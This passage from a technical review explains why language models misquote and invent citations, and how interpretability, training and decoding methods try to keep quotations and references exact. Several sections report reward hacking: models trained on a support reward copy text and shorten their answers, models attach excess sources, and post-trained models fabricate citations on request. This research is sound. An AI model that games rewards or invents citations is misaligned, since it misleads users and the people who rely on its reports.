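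The team then looked for neurons whose activity predicted errors. Out of 1.77 million, they selected between 30 and 224 for each field, and had the model write new references with those neurons switched off. The table shows the accuracy of the field they were targeting:

| Field | Unaltered model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
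| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors. It barely changed accuracy for DOIs and lowered it for years and journals. Each test covered only about 100 references, so the two gains amount to six or seven references each and could be due to chance. Even the comparison with random neurons, which favours the selected ones, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062).

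Amplifying the neurons had a larger but less specific effect. Amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so the damage could come from disturbing the network in general. Switching off neurons is far from a practical remedy, because even the best result left more than three-quarters of author lists wrong.

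### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a more specific reason why a model may invent a reference instead of declining. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

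One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to respond that it cannot answer. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responded that it could find no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

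The same mechanism can fail without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team.

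The model seems to have used the familiarity of a name as a signal that it could answer. This could help explain Zhao and colleagues' finding that fabricated references in published papers tend to name prolific researchers. It also suggests that a model may be more likely to invent a paper by a well-known author than to output "I don't know".

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and that many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

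### Whether models represent the need for exactness

None of these experiments shows that a model represents a requirement to reproduce text exactly. Features for known names affect whether the model answers at all. Chen and colleagues' probes detect whether a field is correct, not whether it had to be exact.

The work on copying comes closest to finding a switch between quoting and paraphrasing, but it does not reveal one. Token heads and concept heads work at the same time, and on ordinary text they usually promote the same word. A model could therefore copy exactly just because its token heads have more influence then. If so, errors should be most common where the source has an unlikely word and the meaning suggests a more likely one. The corrected spellings in Lee and colleagues' transcriptions fit that prediction, although nobody has traced them to particular heads.

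Feucht and colleagues found heads that carry information about the task. When they patched these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. A similar experiment, which they did not run, could patch heads from a prompt for quoting a passage into a prompt for paraphrasing it. If the model then quoted the passage exactly, that would be good evidence that the heads carry an instruction to copy.

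Model size is another reason for caution. Apart from the Anthropic work, these interventions used open models with between 125 million and 32 billion parameters, and some results change with size even within that range. Eichin and colleagues found that ablating a single head stopped recall only in models with up to 1 billion parameters, and that other text overwrote memorised passages less in larger models. The division between token and concept heads may also differ in frontier models, whose weights are mostly unavailable to outside researchers.

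Larger models represent some facts about their task. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for finding words that a model is internally disposed to say, even if it never writes them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method found words for counting, along with "halfway" and "done". Researchers could use the method to check whether a word such as "verbatim" appears when a model begins a quotation or a DOI. To test whether that representation contributes to exact copying, they would still have to suppress it and see whether the copying became less exact, since a model might represent that it is quoting and still get the words wrong.

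## Training models to quote exactly and to compose elsewhere

Developers can try to train a model to separate quoting from composing without knowing how it does either internally. They can show it correct quotations, or score its answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns depends on whether the examples and scoring rules distinguish text that must be quoted exactly from the surrounding text.

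### A quotation syntax and human preferences

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind built at DeepMind. GopherCite was a version of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher that answered questions using documents from Google Search. Every answer contained a claim in the model's own words, the title of a document and a quotation from it. Fixed punctuation separated the parts, so a program could identify which characters had to match the document.

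The team first gave Gopher a few examples in the prompt and had it write tens of thousands of answers in this format. Human raters picked the good ones, which gave about 5,000 training examples. After only 60 steps of training on these, the largest model quoted new documents exactly about 75% of the time.

Raters then compared pairs of answers, and a smaller model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer people would prefer. This *reward model* scored GopherCite's answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by the quotation. Natural Questions contains factual search queries, and ELI5 contains Reddit posts asking for explanations.

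| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on examples, best of 64 by reward | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Each column covers only about 120 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The gains came from choosing better claims and passages. The reward model received the claim and the quotation but not the whole document, so it could not detect quotations that were inaccurate or taken out of context. To guarantee accuracy, the team restricted the tokens the language model could choose inside a quotation.

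Without training, that restriction was of little use, because a model can copy a passage exactly and still choose the wrong one. When the team forced untrained Gopher to quote exactly, raters accepted 20.7% of its ELI5 answers. They accepted 42.1% when a program instead found the passage most similar to Gopher's answer, although that method also chose from eight answers.

GopherCite learned which passage to quote and where to place it in its answer format. Every answer included a quotation, so the model did not have to predict whether one was needed.

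### Rewarding text that matches Wikipedia

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote from memory, without human raters. In their method, Quote-Tuning, the model writes several answers to each question. A program takes every run of 25 characters in an answer and checks whether it occurs in Wikipedia:

score = runs found in Wikipedia / all runs in the answer

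The program then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. A method called direct preference optimisation trains the model to favour the higher-scoring answer.

Training on up to 20,000 questions raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 34.9% to 54.5% on new questions from the same collection, a relative gain of 56%. Three newer models gained between 30% and 50%. The paper's headline gain of up to 130% is higher than any of these, so it presumably comes from the other task, continuing a piece of text. Before this training, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers from Llama 2 gave 50.4%, so the training mostly made the model more consistent at producing the high-scoring answers it already produced occasionally.

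Quote-Tuning seems to teach models to quote more, but not where to quote. The score counts a match in an explanation the same as a match in a quotation, and it does not require quotation marks. In one example, the trained model correctly names Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the basketball player with the most MVP awards, where the original model had named LeBron James. The new answer presents phrases from Wikipedia as the model's own words. The score also rose from 26.8% to 41.4% on ELI5 questions, which were not part of the training.

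Blends also score well. A 120-character sentence contains 96 overlapping runs of 25 characters. If it joins two 60-character fragments from different articles, 72 of those runs still match, so it scores 75%. A real quotation of the same length with one wrong letter in the middle scores 74%. Either would raise the average score of a typical answer, though neither is an accurate quotation.

Quote-Tuning makes answers easier to check, because a program can highlight the matching text and leave the reader to verify the rest. Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained models gave more truthful answers on a standard test.

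### Tying facts to source identifiers

To cite a source, a model has to remember where a fact came from as well as the fact itself. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and trained a model to answer a question and then give the identifier of the document that supported the answer. The model had 1.1 billion parameters, and the 100,000 documents contained facts about invented people. Each identifier combined the first three letters of several surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

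The researchers trained the model to cite half the documents and tested it on the other half, which had appeared only in pretraining. Putting the identifier once at the start or end of each document worked poorly. The researchers suggest that an identifier at the end becomes linked to the whole document rather than to the single fact a question asks about. With the identifier after every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. With random eight-digit identifiers, which are more like DOIs, the figure was 39.8%.

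Repeating a fact in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Its citations improved only when the training data included the same document several times with the sentences in a different order.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this with real documents and used their titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each document, which they call passive indexing, did little. In active indexing, other models wrote practice questions from the documents. Some questions named a title and asked for facts, and others required an answer with the right titles cited. This added about seven times as much text as the original collection. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share of citations that were correct was:

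| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation practice only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Even after active indexing, about 70% of the citations were wrong. The models did better on Wikipedia without indexing, partly because its titles are usually the names of the things people ask about.

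In a separate test on the invented documents, more repetitions of passive indexing enabled the model to supply the title for 74.6% of full documents, up from 27.0%, but its success at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing achieved 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second. As in the experiments with invented biographies, a model can memorise a record and still fail to retrieve it when asked about the fact from another direction.

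Both teams allowed their models to write only identifiers that existed in the collection. This restriction on decoding kept the characters correct, so training improved the choice of source. The remaining errors were real identifiers for the wrong documents, which checking that an identifier exists cannot catch.

### Rewards for checked citations

More recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward citations that pass a check. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the above-average ones more likely.

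In several of these systems, the model only has to point to a source that it has already retrieved. *Veri-R1* (2025) gives its highest evidence reward when the model selects all the relevant evidence and nothing else. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards citation numbers that lead to a stored snippet, and uses another model to judge whether the snippets support the claim. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to search for the paper that a passage should cite, with an all-or-nothing reward that depends only on the model's final selection. Selecting a paper suits references well because software could then fill in the title and DOI from the paper's record.

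Models can also exploit such rewards. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) limits how much a model may retrieve because it could otherwise attach many sources to each claim on the chance that one supports it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a simpler way to exploit them. A common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. Since a copied sentence is almost always supported, this reward can be written as

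R = s_own + ρ(s_copied − s_own)

where ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, and the two s terms are the shares of its own and copied sentences that are supported. In one set of human judgements, these were 87.8% and 98.1%. An answer entirely in the model's own words would then score 87.8% on average, and one made only of copied sentences would score 98.1%.

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. On one set of questions, the results were:

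| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Average length in words | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose every time while the answers became less useful.

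Pham and colleagues propose giving credit for each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question did, and the passages support it. Across four models and five sets of questions, this typically cut the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good as those of the original models.

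This is the clearest success here in training models to compose from sources. But the rule treats a sentence that is mostly quotation as copied, so even an exact, properly marked quotation of this kind gets no more credit than a false statement, and training makes such quotations less likely. A short quotation inside a longer sentence could still get credit.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, came closer to teaching the difference. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow every sentence with a label that lists the source sentences supporting it and classifies how the answer used them, as quotation, compression or inference. A model proposed the training labels and experts checked them. The reward combined similarity to a reference answer with the accuracy of the labels.

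GenProve scored 51.2 out of 100 for label accuracy, compared with 44.6 for the best of 14 other models. Most of that accuracy came from the training examples, since the model already scored 50.5 before reinforcement learning. Quotation was the easiest label to get right and inference the hardest. However, the quotation label also covers close paraphrase, so a correct label doesn't mean the wording is exact. The model also writes each label after its sentence, so the label can't affect the copying.

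Partial credit causes a similar problem in *GRACE* (2026), which rewards extracted evidence according to ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score used in the tests on German law. Under the usual version of that score, leaving "not" out of a 20-word passage reduces the evidence reward by less than 3%.

### A preregistered test of post-training

Ordinary post-training may already encourage fabrication if it rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

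The test had 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works and another third real but rarely cited ones. The rest asked for works that do not exist, so any citation would be false. Naboulsi put the questions to 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model, a version trained on example answers, one trained on preferences and a final release.

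Every model answered each question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases, then used an AI judge with web search for the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was false, so an answer with no citations counted as not fabricated.

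The estimated share of fabricated answers to questions about obscure but real works rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The base models' share was low partly because only 5% to 21% of their answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases.

The results did not support Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where the right citation exists but the model probably doesn't remember it. For each stage of training, the odds of fabrication rose only 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the wrong direction.

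The strongest result came from changing only the prompt:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The changes in base and post-trained models differ by 47.8 points. Length does not explain the effect, because the post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a longer answer. Adding three checkpoints, for a total of 15, gave a difference of 41.5 points. The fall among base models is less reliable, because the only base model among the three, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model.

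The exact percentages are uncertain. The original plan accepted any citation that the databases appeared to confirm, but a hand check found that 8 of 20 such citations were false. Naboulsi had the judge re-examine most such citations. Without that correction, the difference is 33.5 points instead of 47.8. The judge also made errors, and only Naboulsi checked its work.

A simpler explanation than reward hacking is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that is asked for two citations but can't remember any may invent them. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study cannot separate the two explanations. The timing slightly favours instruction following, since most of the rise occurred after training on example answers but before any training on preferences. But models could have learned the same habit from the examples if whoever chose them liked answers with many citations.

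Naboulsi also built a simple classifier that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored a post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted citations without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. No developer is known to have used this classifier as a reward, so the result shows only that such a reward is possible.

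To settle whether the choice of reward matters, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with different rewards. If a copy penalised for false citations fabricated less than the others but followed other instructions equally well, that would show that the choice matters.

### Rewards for abstention

Under ordinary scoring, models do better by guessing than by abstaining, so developers have to add a way to make them decline. GopherCite used a check outside the model, replying "I don't know" if the reward model's score for an answer fell below a threshold. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5.

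Training a model to abstain can easily make it abstain too often. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the model with the copying penalty declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. The share of expected answers in its responses fell by more than half, so it must have declined many questions that the original model could answer.

Changing the prompt can also reduce guessing. In Naboulsi's study, 67.7% of answers contained a citation under the neutral prompt, compared with 31.9% under a prompt to express uncertainty rather than give a wrong citation. These figures count both real and false citations, so the second prompt may also have reduced the number of real ones.

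A model often doesn't need to withhold a whole reference, since it may get the author and title right but not the DOI. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to give a confidence score to each claim, and a filter uses the scores to select which claims to keep before a judge rates the answer. If a model could score each field of a reference in the same way, it could leave out a doubtful DOI.

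Some evidence suggests that models contain information that distinguishes real citations from false ones. Naboulsi trained a probe to tell them apart using the hidden states of Tülu 3 8B. On questions not used in training, the probe gave the false citation the higher error score 89% of the time. But it worked on citations the model had already written, so it could more readily help a system remove a false reference than stop the model from starting one.

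Abstention reduces false references, but it does not make the remaining ones exact. A model that is confident about a paper can still get a page number wrong.

### Training against recitation

Developers also have reason to make exact recall less likely, because a model that recites its training data may reveal private information or reproduce copyrighted text.

One method is *goldfish loss*, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024. It changes the pretraining loss to

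L = −(1/N) Σ g_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where g_t is 0 for the tokens that the training program skips and 1 for the rest, and N is the number of tokens it keeps. The model still reads the skipped tokens, but training never corrects its predictions of them. The program uses a short run of preceding tokens to decide what to skip, so it skips the same tokens every time a passage appears. Otherwise the model could learn them from another copy.

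When the model recites the passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens. If a 40-token passage has ten skipped tokens and the model guesses each correctly 70% of the time, it will recite the whole passage correctly about 3% of the time. The wrong guesses will usually be plausible words. Goldfish loss should therefore turn many exact recitations into near-quotations, which helps with copyright but makes quotations false.

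The effect should differ between quotations and identifiers. Inside a long quotation, the preceding words are always the same, so the program skips the same parts in every copy, however famous the passage is. A DOI is short and may follow a title in one document and a web address in another, so the program would skip different parts of it in different places, and the model could eventually learn the whole string. But if an obscure DOI occurs in only one form, the model may never learn a skipped digit and would have about a 10% chance of guessing it.

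The evidence on whether reducing memorization harms wanted quotations is mostly indirect. Pruning GPT-2-XL destroyed most of its exact recall without harming its general predictions, so a test of general ability can miss the loss of exact recall. In the *HUBBLE* experiments, recall depended mainly on the number of copies in the training data, so removing duplicates should weaken recall of a famous poem as well as a private record. A more direct test would be to train two identical models, except that one uses goldfish loss, and ask both for statutes, verses and references.

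Goldfish loss should impair copying from context less than recall of training text, because the model can search its input for the next words. However, Pham and colleagues tested a penalty that discouraged copying even from passages in the model's input, and answers became much worse. That penalty targeted copying directly, so the result does not show that goldfish loss would have the same effect.

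Developers could reduce the conflict by choosing which texts a model may recite. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that Quote-Tuning should draw only on high-quality, low-risk text. A developer could discourage recall of most training data and reward quotation from public-domain books and statutes. Training would then distinguish between sources, but the model would still have to learn when a quotation was needed.

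### Whether models learn which spans must be exact

The methods differ most in what determines where an exact span begins and ends:

| Method | What training encourages | What marks the exact span | What keeps it exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | Answers and quotations that people prefer | A fixed answer format | Restricted decoding |
| Quote-Tuning | Text that occurs in Wikipedia | Nothing | Nothing |
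| Source-aware training, CitePretrain | The right identifier for a fact | A fixed answer format | Restricted decoding |
| ATTRICITE | The right retrieved paper | The search tool | The stored record |
| GenProve | Correct labels for the use of sources | The model's label, after the sentence | Nothing |
| Credit for the model's own sentences | Supported sentences that are not copied | Nothing | Nothing |
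| Goldfish loss | Good predictions without full recall | Nothing | Nothing |

Of these methods, only GenProve trains the model to classify its own use of a source, and its categories do not separate exact quotation from close paraphrase. In the methods that reliably produce exact text, the answer format or search tool sets in advance where a quotation or identifier goes, and the model learns what to put there.

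A more direct reward could credit text inside quotation marks only if it matched the source exactly, and text outside them only if it was supported and in the model's own words. A model could still earn this reward by quoting in every answer or never quoting. The training questions would therefore need to ask for the exact wording of a source sentence in one case and an explanation of the same sentence in another.

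## Decoding methods that switch between composing and copying

Most answers lack a fixed format like GopherCite's to mark where a quotation belongs, so a decoding method for ordinary text needs another way to determine when to copy, where in the source to start, and when to stop.

### The pointer-generator network

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a network that summarised news articles. At each step it could generate a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 or copy one from the article. It combined the two options in a single probability for each word w:

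P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ aᵢ

P_vocab is the probability of generating w from the vocabulary. The network also spreads its attention over the words of the article, and Σ aᵢ is the total attention on all occurrences of w. The switch p_gen is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step.

One of the test articles reported that Nigeria's new president was confident his administration could "thwart criminals". A network without the copying option wrote that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The table shows how the switch affects that choice, using invented probabilities:

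| Word | P_vocab | Attention | P(w) if p_gen = 0.3 | P(w) if p_gen = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thwart | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.423 | 0.069 |
| destabilize | 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.090 |

When p_gen is 0.3, "thwart" gets a probability of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.423, well above that of the more common word. When p_gen is 0.9, the more common word has the higher probability, even though the network is attending to the right place in the article. The president's name, Muhammadu Buhari, was not in the vocabulary, so the network could write it only by copying.

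The network learned when to copy from pairs of articles and summaries, without labels showing which words to copy. It copied far more in use than in training: the average p_gen fell from 0.53 at the end of training to 0.17 on test articles. See and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network saw the correct previous words during training but only its own words afterwards. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suspects that the network came to depend on copying before it had learned to generate well. The network's summaries copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries.

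A network that copies word by word can still blend real phrases from an article into a false statement. In one summary, Buhari plans to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". According to the article, he planned to fight corruption in the whole country and curb violence in the northeast. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, attribute factual errors in such summaries to attention shifting incorrectly between parts of the article.

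### Copying whole spans

A network that copies one word at a time can make a mistake at every word. *Copy That! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans* (Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt, 2020) added an action that copies a whole span of the source in one step. They designed it for editing, where most of the text stays the same.

To change "a b c d e" into "a b f d e", their network can copy the first two letters, generate "f" and copy the last two. It can also generate or copy each letter separately. In all, 25 sequences of actions give the right output. The training method adds up their probabilities, working through the output piece by piece:

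P(rest of output) = Σ P(action) × P(what remains after that action)

The sum covers every action that produces the correct next letter or letters. This favours long spans without requiring them, because each action could be wrong and longer spans need fewer actions. If each action is right 90% of the time, the three-action route succeeds 73% of the time and a five-action route 59%.

Panthaplackel and colleagues tested the method on repairing faulty Java code. The table gives the share of repairs that matched the programmer's own:

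| Method | Up to 50 tokens | 50 to 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one token at a time | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Copy spans, adding up all correct routes | 17.7% | 8.0% |
| Copy spans, always taking the longest | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| Copy spans, without adding up the routes | 16.9% | 2.5% |

The scores are low because the network also had to find and fix the bug. Nothing inside a copied span can change, so the only possible copying errors are starting or ending the span in the wrong place. Always copying the longest possible span removed most of the benefit, so the network needed to learn where to stop.

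Today's language models have no separate switch like p_gen. Their token-copying heads serve a similar function, but other parts of the network can outweigh them. Newer methods therefore control token choice from outside the network.

### Choosing from a list of valid strings

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. If the allowed outputs form a list, a program can store them in a *prefix tree*, which merges strings that begin the same way. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, illustrate this with three Wikipedia titles, "English language", "English literature" and "France":

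| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | English, France |
| English | language, literature |
| English language | End of title |
| English literature | End of title |
| France | End of title |

The GENRE system uses such a tree to name the Wikipedia page that a passage or question refers to. The tree holds about 6 million titles in roughly 600 megabytes.

The tree checks only one token ahead, so the model can make a poor choice. Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 0.4 and "English" 0.6, because "English grammar" is a likely phrase, but that phrase is not on the list. Greedy decoding takes "English" and must then continue with "language" or "literature", even if the model gives them only 0.03 and 0.02. "English language" has a total probability of 0.018, compared with nearly 0.4 for "France".

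GENRE reduces this problem with *beam search*, which keeps several partial titles (here, ten) and compares their total probabilities. De Cao and colleagues also found it better not to rescale the probabilities of the allowed tokens to add up to 1. In the example, rescaling would raise "English language" from 0.018 to 0.36 and hide how unlikely a continuation it was under the model. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses bias in this kind of decoding.

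Restricting GENRE to real titles raised its average score for identifying people, places and other subjects from 79.6 to 85.1 out of 100. Giving it a short list of candidates for each mention raised the score to 88.8. GENRE can still choose the wrong real title. When asked which Florentine painter took the name Bronzino after his uncle's death, it ranked "Florence" above the expected page, "Bronzino".

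Meaningful titles also work better than arbitrary identifiers. When De Cao and colleagues trained a version of GENRE to write numerical page identifiers instead of titles, accuracy on one test fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. A DOI is more like those numbers than like a title, so a tree of valid DOIs would stop a model from inventing one but would do little to help it find the right one.

The tree prevents chimeric citations only if it contains complete records rather than separate fields. In the earlier example of three papers about salt marshes, separate lists of authors, titles, journals and years would still allow all 81 combinations, 78 of them false. A tree of complete records would allow only the three real references. After writing "Alder", the model could continue only with the rest of Alder's record, though that could still be the wrong paper to cite.

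Developers can also restrict output with a pattern or a grammar, which is a looser constraint and gives a weaker guarantee. A pattern can ensure that a DOI begins with "10." and has a slash in the right place, but most of the false references that İlter and others found already met those requirements.

### Quoting from an indexed collection

A prefix tree suits titles and records, but a quotation can start at any word of any document. Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Search Engines*, solved this with a text index called an FM-index. Their system, SEAL, can find every occurrence of any string of tokens and list the tokens that follow it. If "carbon" appears in the collection only in "carbon tax", "carbon dioxide" and "carbon atom", the model may write only "tax", "dioxide" or "atom" after "carbon".

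To build the index, a program takes every rotation of the text, sorts the rotations alphabetically, and keeps the first and last column of the sorted list. For the string CABAC, with $ marking the end, the columns are:

| Sorted rotation | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| $CABAC | $ | C |
| ABAC$C | A | C |
| AC$CAB | A | B |
| BAC$CA | B | A |
| C$CABA | C | A |
| CABAC$ | C | $ |

In the original text, the last character of each rotation comes just before its first character. To find "AC", the program selects the two rows that begin with C. One of them ends with A, so "AC" occurs once. The program can extend the search backwards in the same way for a string of any length, and the search time does not depend on the size of the collection. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, the index took up 8.8 gigabytes, less than the 13.4 gigabytes of plain text. SEAL needs no second copy of the text because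 the index can reproduce it.

SEAL is a search engine that finds documents using strings generated by a language model. Given the query "can you predict earthquakes", the model produced useful phrases such as "earthquakes can be predicted", but also "Seismic risk in Malta", an irrelevant title from the collection that a separate scoring step discarded. When Bevilacqua and colleagues removed the constraint and instead threw away any string that did not occur in the collection, the share of questions with an answer among the top 100 passages fell only from 86.3% to 86.2%. The constraint ensured that the strings occurred in the collection, but the model and the scoring step selected the useful ones.

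Later systems apply the same idea to larger or more specialised collections. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses an FM-index for exact searches at internet scale, and *LegalSearchLM* (2025) uses one to ensure that generated text occurs in a collection of legal cases. *MindRef* (2024) describes both kinds of constraint, with a prefix tree for a document's title and an FM-index for the opening words of a passage in a set of documents. Choosing the document first should reduce the risk of quoting accurately from the wrong source, such as an outdated version of a statute when the collection contains several.

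*ReFactX* (2025) lets a model write freely but, when it states a fact, restricts its output to an index of facts from the database Wikidata. One model gave the wrong birth date for the film director Danny Boyle when writing freely and the right one under the constraint. The constraint guarantees that the string exists in the index, and here it can also determine the date, because only one may be left once the model has named the person and the kind of fact. If the model named the wrong person, it would give that person's birth date just as reliably.

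These methods also depend on the model switching into constrained writing when it quotes. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, 2026) restricts quoted spans to continuous text from the retrieved documents. Signé says the guarantee of exact wording applies when the system enters its extraction mode correctly. If the model writes a quotation without entering that mode, the restriction doesn't apply and the wording may differ from the source.

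### How CopyGen copies a span

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents CopyGen and tests it on contracts, scientific articles, code and random keys. CopyGen leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds three small trained networks that determine when to copy, how much to propose and how much to accept.

Before each token, CopyGen checks whether to start copying. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If the run has fewer than five tokens, the model continues writing as usual. Otherwise, the first small network uses the run's length and the model's hidden state to choose between copying and ordinary writing.

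The second network estimates how many tokens to copy. CopyGen then proposes that many tokens from the source, starting where the matching run ends. If the run occurs in several places, CopyGen can try more than one of them.

**Checking.** The model then processes the proposed tokens and gives a score, called a *logit*, to every possible token at each position. CopyGen calculates a margin:

margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

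A positive margin means the source token is the model's first choice. The third network adds a correction of at most 8 points in either direction. Since a difference of d points corresponds to odds of e^d to 1, the largest correction can overturn a preference of nearly 3,000 to 1.

CopyGen accepts the proposed tokens before the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less, and discards the rest. If it accepts none, the model generates a single token, and CopyGen applies the same kind of correction to tokens that would continue the source.

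Suppose a user asks for part of Watson and Crick's sentence, ending at "mechanism". The model has written "the specific pairing we have postulated", which is long enough to start copying, and CopyGen proposes the next seven words. With invented margins, the check might go like this:

| Proposed word | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediately | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | Accept |
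| suggests | −0.4 | +1.5 | 1.1 | Accept |
| a | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | Accept |
| possible | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | Accept |
| copying | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | Accept |
| mechanism | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | Accept |
| for | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.7 | Stop |

Without the corrections, the model would make both errors that CopyGen is designed to prevent. It would *drift* at "suggests", writing a more probable word such as "suggested" in the middle of the quotation. It would also *overrun* at "for" by continuing to copy the source past the end of the requested text.

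Both errors occur where the margin is near zero. A fixed rule cannot correct both, because raising every margin prevents drift but encourages overruns. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin, the average exact match for Qwen3-8B on contracts, articles and code rose from 58.0% to 59.5%. With the trained corrections, it reached 72.9%.

### Results on contracts, articles, code and keys

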